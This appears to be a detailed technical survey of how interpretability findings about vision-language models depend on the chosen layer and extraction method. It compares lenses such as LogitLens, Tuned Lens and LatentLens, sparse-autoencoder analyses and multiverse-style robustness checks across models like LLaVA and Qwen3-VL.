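# How far interpretability findings about vision-language models depend on the layer and the extraction method

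## Models, layers, extraction methods and the claims they support

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together, for instance to match pictures with captions or answer questions about a photograph. Interpretability researchers try to find out which concepts, such as "dog" or "red", a VLM represents internally. They choose a layer (one processing step in the network), collect its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes), and use an extraction method to turn these into readable concepts. The network's design does not determine which layer or method to use, and either choice can change the result.

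*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured how many visual tokens, the vectors that stand for single image patches inside a model, resemble words that fit the picture. With a common method that scores each token against the language model's output vocabulary, an automatic judge accepted 24% of the tokens as interpretable. The judge accepted 68% with the paper's own method, which compares the tokens to words in the context of whole sentences. Both figures are averages over the same 15 VLMs and the same set of layers, so whether most visual tokens appear readable as language depends here on the extraction method.

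### Two ways of joining images and text

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, is the standard example of a contrastive VLM. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and each ends in a linear projection into a shared space. Training compares vectors in that space by cosine similarity:

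$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Given a batch of N image-text pairs, training raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion mismatched pairs. The objective compares only the final projected vectors, so an activation from halfway up the image encoder has no ready-made counterpart in text, and researchers need a further step to match it to a word.

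Generative VLMs instead feed image features to a language model, which then writes text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential example, LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model Vicuna. A projector maps the encoder's features into the language model's input space. In the original LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix W, which turns the encoder's features Z into visual tokens H = W·Z. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, then trained W and the language model together, keeping the vision encoder frozen throughout. They also considered features from both before and after the encoder's last layer, so building the model already involved choosing a layer.

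### One image on its way through the model

The successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the input resolution to 336 × 336 pixels (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The vision encoder cuts each image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026) and passes the patch vectors through 24 layers. In one variant, the projector then converts each patch from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the width of that variant's language model (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The resulting visual tokens join the tokens of the user's question and go through the language model, which has 32 layers in the 7B version (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). "Layer 20" could therefore mean a layer of the vision encoder or of the language model, and anyone reporting a result has to say which.

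Each token position in the language model has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, write the update as

$$h^{p}_{(l+1)} = h^{p}_{(l)} + a^{p}_{(l)} + m^{p}_{(l)}$$

Here h is the residual stream at position p and layer l. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from position p and the positions before it. The term m comes from a feed-forward network (MLP) that works on position p alone.

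In this equation the stream is a running sum, so the vector at layer 20 still contains whatever the first 19 layers wrote, unless a later layer cancelled it. Finding "dog" at layer 20 therefore doesn't show that layer 20 computed it. And because tokens can't attend to later tokens, visual tokens that come before the question can't contain information about it, while the text tokens after them can combine information from both. Moving the measurement from a visual token to the last text token therefore changes what information is available, even at the same layer.

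An early language-model layer in some newer models, such as Qwen3-VL, isn't equivalent to one in LLaVA. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), features from three depths of the vision encoder each go through their own projector, and the model adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. In those layers, the update equation therefore has a fourth term at the visual positions. This design is called DeepStack, after an earlier model. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* that the original DeepStack instead uses its extra inputs for a higher-resolution view of the image. Depth also differs within a single model family. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists 28 language-model layers for the 2B version of Qwen3-VL and 36 for the 4B and 8B versions, so layer 18 is the midpoint in the larger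 two and almost two thirds of the way up in the smallest.

### From activations to concepts

An extraction method is the whole procedure that turns activations into concepts, including the algorithm, the data and the token position. It usually produces a concept vector, a direction in activation space that the researcher takes to represent a concept.

Two common methods produce a concept vector from labelled examples. The first uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. If the probe is linear, its weights form a concept vector. The second method is simpler and produces a class-mean vector. For the concept "dog", this is the mean activation over pictures with dogs minus the mean over a reference set. The two vectors can point in different directions, because the class-mean vector includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of pictures,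 such as lawns and leashes, while the probe's weights reflect whatever helps to separate them.

Without labels, a researcher can learn a dictionary, a set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate the activations, and then work out what each entry means. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that learn dictionaries in which only a few entries are active for any one input. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs to extract visual, textual and mixed concepts. A lens describes an activation by the words or text representations that score highest against it, without first learning concepts. Both methods in the opening case work this way.

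All of these methods only read the activations. In steering, the researcher shifts the activations along a concept vector and checks whether the model's output changes accordingly.

### The choices behind a finding

Any finding of this kind depends on at least nine choices. The table lists them, along with the settings used by Parekh and colleagues, who looked for the finer concepts that a captioning model represents when it produces a word such as "dog".

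| Choice | What the researcher has to settle | Setting of Parekh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which network, at which size | DePALM: a CLIP encoder and the language model OPT-6.7B, both frozen |
| Component | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, single neurons | Residual stream of the language model |
| Layer | Which depth, and in which stack | Layer 31, the last before the output vocabulary |
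| Token position | Visual tokens, question tokens, generated words | The first position where the model outputs the target word |
| Pooling | How to combine many token vectors into one | None, since they use one position |
| Data | Which images and labels | COCO images with the word in both the model's and a human caption |
| Algorithm | Probe, class mean, dictionary, lens, and their settings | A dictionary of 20 entries with non-negative, sparse weights |
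| Labelling | How an entry gets its name | The five most activating images, and the top-scoring vocabulary words after filtering |
| Score | What counts as success | Quality of the image and word labels, overlap between entries, usefulness on new images |

Parekh and colleagues give reasons for several of these settings. They prefer the residual stream to the attention or MLP output because it holds the accumulated result of all earlier layers. But other researchers could defend other settings just as well. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts a large literature into analyses of tokens, embeddings, neurons, layers and whole architectures. The toolkit released in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) can extract outputs from any layer of 16 base VLMs. With only three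 reasonable options for each of the nine choices, there are 19,683 ways to run one study.

Some of these choices will matter more than others, but even one step can make a considerable difference. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* introduces a technique for extracting visual concepts and reports that it improves the match between concept descriptions and their images by up to 45% over an existing SAE method on LLaVA-NeXT.

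### Five kinds of claim

How much of this variation a finding ought to withstand depends on what it asserts.

The weakest claim is that a concept is present. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) makes claims of this type. Its method, GRACE, breaks image embeddings from models like CLIP into concepts from a vocabulary, and the result agrees better with human judgments than earlier decompositions do. A presence claim needs to hold at only one layer. It should hold up with new images, a new random seed and a different reasonable algorithm, and it should clearly beat a null baseline, which is the result of running the same procedure after removing the concept signal, for instance by shuffling the labels. Failing to find a concept is much weaker evidence than finding one. GRACE cannot report a concept that its vocabulary lacks, and the 24% in the opening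 case turned out to be little evidence of what the tokens contain.

A claim about location places a concept or processing step at certain depths. *Where Vision Becomes Text* looks in five VLMs for the bottleneck through which written text in an image reaches the language model's processing, and according to Du and colleagues its position depends on the architecture. Findings can legitimately vary with architecture, and with depth, since depth is what the claim is about. But the location should not change when a researcher swaps one arbitrary tool for another that supposedly measures the same thing. Often the tools turn out to measure different things. The vocabulary-based lens in the opening case finds few interpretable tokens in early language-model layers and, for most models, many more in late ones. Krojer and colleagues attribute this to the lens, which works best close to the output.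 It may well be true that visual tokens in those models come to resemble output words late, but it doesn't follow that they become meaningful late.

Comparing locations across models also requires choosing between absolute position ("layer 3") and relative position ("halfway up"). Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates the two and tests small text-only models trained from different random seeds. Components that attend to the preceding token emerged at nearly the same point in training in every seed, but their positions varied more. When Trott used another reasonable measure of the same behaviour, the result about timing held but the result about position did not. This suggests that claims about location are more fragile than claims about timing, though the evidence covers only one simple behaviour in small models.

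A claim of relative strength is that one concept matters more, or is more clearly represented, than another. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranks visual concepts in this way, using concept vectors from linear models, to find shortcuts in medical image tasks. A ranking should stay the same when the number and quality of examples per concept change and when the score is rescaled. Otherwise a concept with a thousand clean examples can outrank one with fifty noisy examples only because its vector is better estimated. If the order reverses between neighbouring layers, a paper should report a layer profile (a curve of the score against depth) for each concept, because a single ranking would hide the reversal.

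Researchers can show that two models differ only if their method suits both equally well. Krojer and colleagues trained nine VLMs in one controlled set-up. When they compared visual tokens with the language models' input vocabulary, 34–62% of the tokens were interpretable in the models built on OLMo and under 20% in those built on Qwen2. With their sentence-based method, 60–85% were interpretable across layers in almost all the models. Most of the gap between OLMo and Qwen2 therefore reflected how well the first method fitted each language model. A claimed difference should hold when the method changes and when layers are matched by relative instead of absolute depth.

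The hardest claim to support is that the model uses the concept, which reading activations alone cannot establish. The work on GRACE does not claim a causal link between its decomposition and the model's behaviour, and Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied effects on behaviour. Du and colleagues intervened by giving Qwen3-VL and the original DeepStack conflicting versions of a photograph, with one object recoloured from red to blue either at the language model's input or only at the deeper layers where image features enter again. In DeepStack, recolouring at the deeper layers changed 63% of the answers about the object, and recolouring at the input changed 5%. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring at the deeper layers changed none.

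Qwen3-VL can use its deeper image inputs. On synthetic images of striped shapes, conflicting features at the deeper layers switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main input was clean and 81% when it was mildly blurred. A claim that a model uses or ignores an input should hold across different images, intervention strengths and ways of scoring the answer, or include the conditions under which it holds.

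### What counts as a robust finding

A finding is robust if it holds across a stated range of reasonable layers and extraction methods. Stating the range matters because no finding holds under every choice, and readers can't judge a range the researcher leaves implicit. Which choices are reasonable depends on the claim. For example, a presence claim doesn't need to hold in every layer, and a claim about one model doesn't need to hold in another.

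In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the defensible options for every choice, runs the study under their combinations and checks when the conclusion holds. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought this method into machine learning and found, for example, that claims about which training algorithm is better depend heavily on the learning rate. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied it to interpretability by studying circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. The study used one text-only model, GPT-2 small, and one task, working out who receives something in a sentence. Mahale varied seven choices, took every option from a published implementation, and got a usable circuit from 7,561 combinations. Of these, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in the middle.

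Some of that disagreement arises because different settings select circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, two settings still disagreed about the layer band 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the circuits provide some information about location, but not enough to settle it. Mahale proposes accepting a conclusion at tolerance α only if at least a share 1 − α of the defensible settings lead to it. The claim about layers fails even at the loosest tolerance in the study, which requires 80% agreement. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for concept vectors in VLMs, which are a different object in a different kind of model. The rule still applies there, and it requires researchers to write down which settings count as defensible before anyone argues about the result.

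## Reading visual tokens as words

Lenses are the easiest extraction methods to compare, because most of them need no training and have few settings. Krojer and colleagues point out that the common ones are versions of a single algorithm. It starts from a set of candidate descriptions, each paired with a reference vector r. Given an activation h, it scores every reference vector with a similarity function f,

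$$s_j = f(h, r_j)$$

then keeps the k highest scores and returns the descriptions that go with them. If two lenses describe the same activation differently, the cause lies in the reference vectors or in the similarity function.

### Which vectors to compare with

EmbeddingLens takes its reference vectors from the language model's input embeddings, the table where the model looks up a vector for each vocabulary token it reads, and uses cosine similarity. LogitLens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text-only models in 2020, takes its reference vectors from the output matrix, which turns last-layer activations into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Its similarity function is the inner product.

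LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short phrases from Visual Genome, a dataset of described image regions, through each language model and stored the activations of their tokens at eight layers. The activation for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" therefore reflects the words before it. The researchers kept at most 20 activations per vocabulary token at each layer. LatentLens matches visual tokens to these activations by cosine similarity, and a visual token from one layer can match a text activation from any of the eight.

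| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity function | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Input embeddings of the vocabulary | Cosine | None |
| LogitLens | Output matrix | Inner product | None |
| Tuned Lens | Output matrix | Inner product, after a learned transformation of the activation | Training one transformation per layer |
| LatentLens | Activations of words in phrases, from eight layers | Cosine | Storing about 26 GB of text vectors per language model |

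LogitLens, EmbeddingLens and LatentLens can give very different results for the same image patch. In a model that joins the language model OLMo to the image encoder SigLIP, the top LogitLens tokens for one patch at the input were "cir", "faucet" and "rawn". EmbeddingLens gave "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", and one of the top LatentLens phrases was "the cat's tail is frizzy".

### Why LogitLens favours late layers

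A language model only ever applies its output matrix to activations from the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output as a function of the activation at any earlier layer ℓ:

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big)\,W_U$$

Here F is what each remaining layer adds to the residual stream, Norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the output matrix. LogitLens sets the sum to zero. This omits very little near the output, but nearly all of the model's updates at layer 2. If the omitted updates are far from zero on average, LogitLens gives the output matrix a kind of vector it never receives in normal use. Layers can also represent the same feature in different directions, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift.

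LogitLens has shown two problems in text-only models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some vocabulary items over others, and its average output differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the top LogitLens token often repeated the input token at more than half the layers.

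Their remedy, Tuned Lens, learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer and applies LogitLens to the transformed activation:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts A and b to bring the resulting distribution over tokens as close as possible to the one the model produces at its last layer. On text, the resulting predictions are much closer to the final output than those of LogitLens, and much less biased.

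Tuned Lens did not reliably make visual tokens more interpretable. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens for four of their models. The share of interpretable tokens rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three, most sharply from 34.3% to 25.2% in the model that combines OLMo and CLIP. In that model, Tuned Lens raised the share at early layers but lowered it by 31–44 percentage points at layers 24–31.

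A likely reason is that Tuned Lens imitates the last-layer output. These VLMs are trained only to predict caption words, so their last-layer output at an image position doesn't have to name the patch. LogitLens has a related weakness, since it uses the output matrix, which encodes what comes next. On a picture of written text, Krojer and colleagues found a visual token that LatentLens described as "couch" and LogitLens as "potato", which is a sensible next word but isn't written in the patch.

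### The first results with LogitLens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied LogitLens to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5. They took 170 photographs with a fairly large labelled object and measured the share of the object's patches whose top token was the object's name. At the best layer for each image, this share averaged 23.7%, and the best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was 6.5%, at an average layer of 25.1 out of 29. They concluded that the language model gradually refines visual tokens towards words, though nobody trained it to do so.

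The 23.7% nearly matches the 24% average that Krojer and colleagues report for LogitLens, but this is a coincidence, because the two studies measured differently. Neo and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each image, which gives a higher figure than any fixed layer would, but they accepted only the name of the object class, which lowers it. For example, tokens on a patterned sweater decoded to "diam" (as in "diamond") and "cross", which describe the patch well but count as failures. Krojer and colleagues averaged over layers and accepted any related word among the top five.

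Other experiments in the same paper suggest that visual tokens carry meaning many layers before LogitLens can decode it. Before the tokens entered the language model, Neo and colleagues replaced those covering an object and its immediate surroundings, 33 on average, with an average token. LLaVA-1.5 then failed to mention the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it, and gave a wrong answer to 87% of the questions it had answered correctly. Replacing 40 random tokens changed 2% of the descriptions and none of the answers. The information that identifies the object was therefore already in those tokens at the input.

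Neo and colleagues also blocked the final text token from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Blocking this attention in layers 1–10 had no effect on performance, while blocking it in layers 15–24 reduced performance to 82% of its normal level. This suggests that the model fetches information from the visual tokens in its middle and late layers, but those tokens may have held the information all along.

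Later LogitLens studies found a similar pattern across layers. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), visual tokens on a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. Even late layers aren't always readable without further processing. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches at layers 26–28 decoded to commas and words such as "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component that the activations shared with text in general, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

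Replacing the output matrix with the input embeddings is enough to change the layer profile. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied the EmbeddingLens procedure, which they call EmbedLens, to models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families. They checked whether the names of the objects in a photograph appeared among the top five words of any visual token. In early and middle layers, the names appeared more often with EmbedLens than with LogitLens. The criterion is loose, because the 576 visual tokens of a LLaVA-1.5 image yield up to 2,880 words, but it was equally loose for LogitLens.

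### What LatentLens found

Krojer and colleagues built nine of their 15 VLMs themselves by combining three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector, on detailed captions, so the language model cannot have learned to turn visual tokens into words during the VLM's training. The other six VLMs were existing ones, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

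The controlled study drew one random patch from each of 100 images and applied three lenses at nine layers of each of the nine models, which produced 24,300 sets of five words. GPT-5 judged each set using the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the five words. It could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (a related idea or activity) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of its five words.

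To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. The judge agreed with their majority vote in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good enough to support large differences between lenses. But the paper reports agreement only for all three lenses together, so GPT-5 could have been more lenient towards one of them. With 100 patches, each point in a layer profile has a 95% margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so small rises and falls between neighbouring layers mean little.

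On average over all 15 models, EmbeddingLens reached 32%, between LogitLens at 24% and LatentLens at 68%. The layer profiles differ even more than the averages:

- With LogitLens, fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable in the early layers of all nine controlled models. In the OLMo models the share rose to 60–80% at layers 24 and 30. Three models never showed the late rise: LLaMA3 with DINOv2, LLaMA3 with SigLIP, and Qwen2 with SigLIP.
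- With EmbeddingLens, the language model mattered more than depth. The LLaMA3 models, at 20–50%, fell between the OLMo and Qwen2 models.
- With LatentLens, the share stayed high at every depth, though some OLMo models dropped to about 53% at the final layer.

Close to the output, LogitLens and LatentLens roughly agree on the OLMo models, so their disagreement there is mostly about early and middle layers.

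Results varied much more across the existing VLMs. LatentLens found 86% of tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 78% in Molmo-72B, but only 55–62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33–35% in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Krojer and colleagues write in their abstract that most visual tokens are interpretable in all the models and layers they studied, but their averages for the last two models contradict this. EmbeddingLens also did well on Molmo-72B, at 70%, so the advantage of LatentLens depends on the model.

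The share of visual tokens that can be read as words may have a ceiling below 100%. Fan and colleagues sorted visual tokens at the language model's input and found that only about 60% carried information specific to the image. The rest were nearly identical across images, and in LLaVA-1.5, deleting those that act as attention sinks did not reduce performance. The 60% is close to the LatentLens score for LLaVA-1.5, but the two figures use different criteria and may not refer to the same tokens.

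High interpretability also doesn't mean that a model describes images well. The three models with DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, had visual tokens about as interpretable as those of the models with CLIP and SigLIP. But their captions scored 4.3–4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6–7.1 for the CLIP and SigLIP models.

### Early visual tokens and middle-layer text

Since LatentLens stores text vectors from several layers, it also shows which layer's text vectors a visual token resembles most. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input mostly resemble text vectors from layers 8–16 rather than from the input, and call this the Mid-Layer Leap. In the model that combines OLMo and SigLIP, most of the closest matches for these tokens came from layer 8. From about that layer on, visual tokens matched text vectors from their own layer.

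A plausible explanation is that visual tokens already carry context when they enter the language model, because patches exchange information in the image encoder. A text token starts as an entry from a lookup table and needs several layers to absorb its context. Consistent with this, visual tokens in the frozen language models changed little, often keeping a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their starting vector through the middle layers. For text tokens, the similarity was often below 0.4 by layer 4.

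Fan and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method. They found that the vector lengths of the informative visual tokens matched those of activations in the middle of the language model, and that inserting visual tokens at middle layers was sufficient even for tasks that benefit from further visual processing. Krojer and colleagues also cite experiments in which images synthesised to match text vectors have recognisable content from the first layer.

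The exact layer numbers are less reliable. For the controlled models, the stored text vectors came only from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and the last two, so "layer 8" means that layer 8 gave the closest match among these. The input embeddings weren't among the candidates. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the leap went to layer 4 out of 28, well before the middle. In the combination of Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's own layer. That could happen if the text vectors at layer 16 were close to almost everything. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few extreme dimensions dominate the cosine similarity and found no systematic sign of it, but they didn't measure which layers random vectors would match.

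### Does a richer reference set produce matches by itself?

The size of LatentLens's reference collection explains little of its advantage over LogitLens. Krojer and colleagues tested this on three models by randomly discarding parts of the collection, which contains millions of vectors. On average, 71.6% of tokens were interpretable with the full collection, 72.5% with 10% of it, 67.3% with 1%, and 58.4% with 0.1%. At 0.1%, LatentLens has fewer reference vectors than the language models have vocabulary tokens, but it still does far better than LogitLens usually does.

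However, random deletion doesn't change the kind of text, which could matter more. All the phrases describe pictures, so they contain many words such as "white", "trees" and "background". The full vocabulary also includes fragments of computer code such as "CascadeType", which LogitLens returned for an image patch. A judge who accepts words for anything in the image will often accept a word from a picture description, even if it was chosen at random. LatentLens also had a smaller advantage because the judge saw its matches as whole words, while the other two lenses often returned pieces of words.

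A null baseline would show how much this matters. One could show the judge LatentLens words from a different image, or apply the lens to random vectors. Krojer and colleagues report neither test. The closest substitutes are variations in how they trained the combination of OLMo and CLIP:

| Training of the projector | Interpretable tokens | Top-five words shared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
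| Original | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Single matrix instead of a three-layer network | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom" instead of captioning | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| Captioning, stopped after 100 of 12,000 steps | 11.7% | not reported |

The bottom row is encouraging for LatentLens. With the same phrases and the same judge, an almost untrained projector gives only 11.7%, so the judge doesn't accept picture-related words automatically. The row above is less encouraging. It comes from a model trained only to classify whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the image. Its tokens shared no top-five words with the original model, yet the judge accepted 38.1% of them because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these words may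 reflect what the tokens encode, since representing "upper" would help with that task. But the rate for uninformative tokens could plausibly be anywhere between 11.7% and 38.1%, which makes the 33–35% average in the two large VLMs hard to interpret. The 60–85% in the controlled models is well above both figures.

Most of the accepted words were also specific to the patch. Between 65% and 75% named something visible in the box, and only about one in seven referred to another part of the image. A stricter judge would therefore lower the scores without removing most of the matches. One could separate the effect of context from that of word choice by limiting LogitLens and EmbeddingLens to the 26,862 vocabulary tokens that occur in the LatentLens collection.

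Descriptions of individual tokens are less stable than the percentages. Changing only the random seed left the share of interpretable tokens almost unchanged but replaced half of the top five words, usually with similar ones. The choice of phrases also affects the descriptions. In a small test on 20 tokens, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the best-matching phrases over several rounds, keeping those with the highest similarity. Similarity rose for 17 tokens, and the top word changed for seven of those. The claim that most visual tokens resemble meaningful text is therefore better supported than a claim that a particular token means "building" and not "facade".

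### A lens built from attention heads

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) returned to the output vocabulary in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* and successfully used it to read visual tokens at early layers. They placed random English words on photographs, asked four VLMs to transcribe them, and looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is one of the parallel units through which a layer copies information between positions. When the researchers disabled the 10% of heads that most strongly promoted the right word, the models could no longer transcribe the text.

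These heads turned out to work on ordinary image content too. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". For every head, two weight matrices determine what it writes when it attends to a given vector. Multiplying the two and adding up the products over the selected heads gives a single matrix L, and the new lens applies LogitLens to the transformed activation:

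$$\mathrm{VerbalLens}(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(L\,h)$$

This verbalization lens produces readable words from layer 0 of the language model. It scored about as well as LatentLens on three VLMs, using the LatentLens judge on 100 images and six layers per model. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one of the two models with low LatentLens scores, it scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens, so the low score was largely a limitation of LatentLens. One of the creators of LatentLens co-wrote this study, so it isn't a fully independent check, but its results are unfavourable to LatentLens where the two methods differ.

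The comparison also helps explain why LogitLens fails in early layers. Tuned Lens and the verbalization lens have almost the same form, since both multiply the activation by a matrix and then apply the output vocabulary. Tuned Lens fits its matrix to reproduce the model's final output at the image position, while the verbalization lens builds its matrix from the heads that carry image content to the position where the model writes its answer. Only the verbalization lens works on visual tokens, so an output vocabulary can describe early layers if the lens first translates the activation in the right way.

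Feucht and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need a judge. They compared the highest probability that a lens gave to an object's name in photographs with and without that object. The verbalization lens separated the two groups at all layers, and LogitLens only at late ones. Unlike the judge's percentages, this result can't come from generic words that suit any picture. However, LogitLens's results across layers depended on how the separation was scored. When the researchers measured only how well the probabilities ranked the images, ignoring the size of the probabilities, LogitLens did noticeably better on the Qwen models.

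The new lens offered only a small improvement in locating objects in the image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between its predicted region and the true region was 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.161 for LogitLens and 0.167 for a lens made from randomly chosen heads. On the 2B model, the random heads did clearly worse than the new lens, scoring 0.157 against 0.249.

### Whether the words matter to the model

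Krojer and colleagues tried to test whether the words from LatentLens matter to a VLM's behaviour by removing either interpretable or uninterpretable visual tokens and comparing the harm to captions. Some language models behaved strangely, and they considered the results too preliminary to publish. Words read from visual tokens may not affect the output. Neo and colleagues found that LogitLens decoded some background tokens as numbers, which seemed to count the objects in the image, such as apples. Removing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and LogitLens still showed the numbers afterwards.

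There is some evidence that the directions found by the verbalization lens affect what the model outputs. Feucht and colleagues ran their transformation backwards to obtain a concept vector for a word, then used it to edit the visual tokens of Qwen3-VL models. They removed the part of each activation that pointed towards one concept and added another concept in its place. After they replaced "ant" with "iPod", the 2B model described a reddish-brown iPod resting on a green plant stem. Across 256 images, these edits changed the captions more effectively than edits with vectors taken straight from the output matrix. They worked best when the added concept was stronger than the one it replaced. The edits covered every layer and image position at once, so they can't show at which depth the model relies on these directions.

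## The layer at which images and text align

Researchers disagree about how early a VLM represents a pictured dog and the word "dog" in the same way. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) puts the match at around layer 18 of a 26-layer language model. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) finds it at layer 1 for many concepts. The two groups studied different models and measured different things, so both could be right.

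### Text features at image positions

Venhoff and colleagues built a VLM by joining CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2B-it, a small language model from Google. They kept both frozen and trained only a linear projector between them. The resulting model is weaker than LLaVA-1.5 (39.6% against 62.0% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images), but freezing the language model let them reuse SAEs that other researchers had trained on the text activations of every layer of Gemma 2. Because the language model never changed, those SAEs still describe its text features, and Venhoff and colleagues could apply them to the 256 visual tokens of an image.

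They first measured how well the SAEs reconstruct these tokens. For N visual tokens v at layer l, the reconstruction error is

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert v_l^i - \mathrm{SAE}_l(v_l^i)\rVert^2$$

A low error means that text features are enough to build the visual tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also measured sparsity, the share of dictionary entries active at each token, because text normally activates few. Both measures could look good even if the active entries were unrelated to the image, so the researchers took the three most active entries across all of an image's visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image. They first discarded entries that respond to more than 5% of images or more than 0.5% of the text data, since such entries are rarely interpretable. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on text that explicitly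 stated each image's relevant content.

All three measures converged around layer 18. Before that, the error and the number of active entries fell, and the descriptions matched the images increasingly often. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that visual tokens are misaligned with language features in earlier layers and fully mapped onto them from the middle-to-late layers on. Neo and colleagues had also found a late match, but they used LogitLens, which works best near the output and so could have made the match appear late. Text SAEs exist for every layer, so the same limitation can't explain the result from Venhoff and colleagues.

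The reconstruction error isn't divided by the length of the activation, so doubling the length of a visual token could roughly quadruple its error. Fan and colleagues found that informative visual tokens enter the language model with lengths typical of its middle layers. Some of the error in early layers might therefore come from visual tokens that are too long for those layers, regardless of their direction.

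The late match also doesn't hold for every language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same reconstruction and sparsity measures on VLMs built from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Visual tokens came to resemble text in the later layers of the Gemma models but never did in the LLaMA model.

Kravets and colleagues then moved the match to the first layer by changing how they trained the projector. To the usual loss for predicting text, they added the reconstruction error of the text SAEs at a chosen set of layers M:

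$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(v_l)-v_l\rVert^2$$

The error fell, as expected, because training minimised it directly. The rate at which the most active entries described the image also rose more than threefold on average, though it was not part of the loss. Performance on standard benchmarks dropped slightly for the smallest model and mostly improved for the LLaMA model. So the depth at which visual tokens look like text depends partly on the projector's training objective, and the LLaMA model could answer questions about images without its visual tokens looking like text at any layer.

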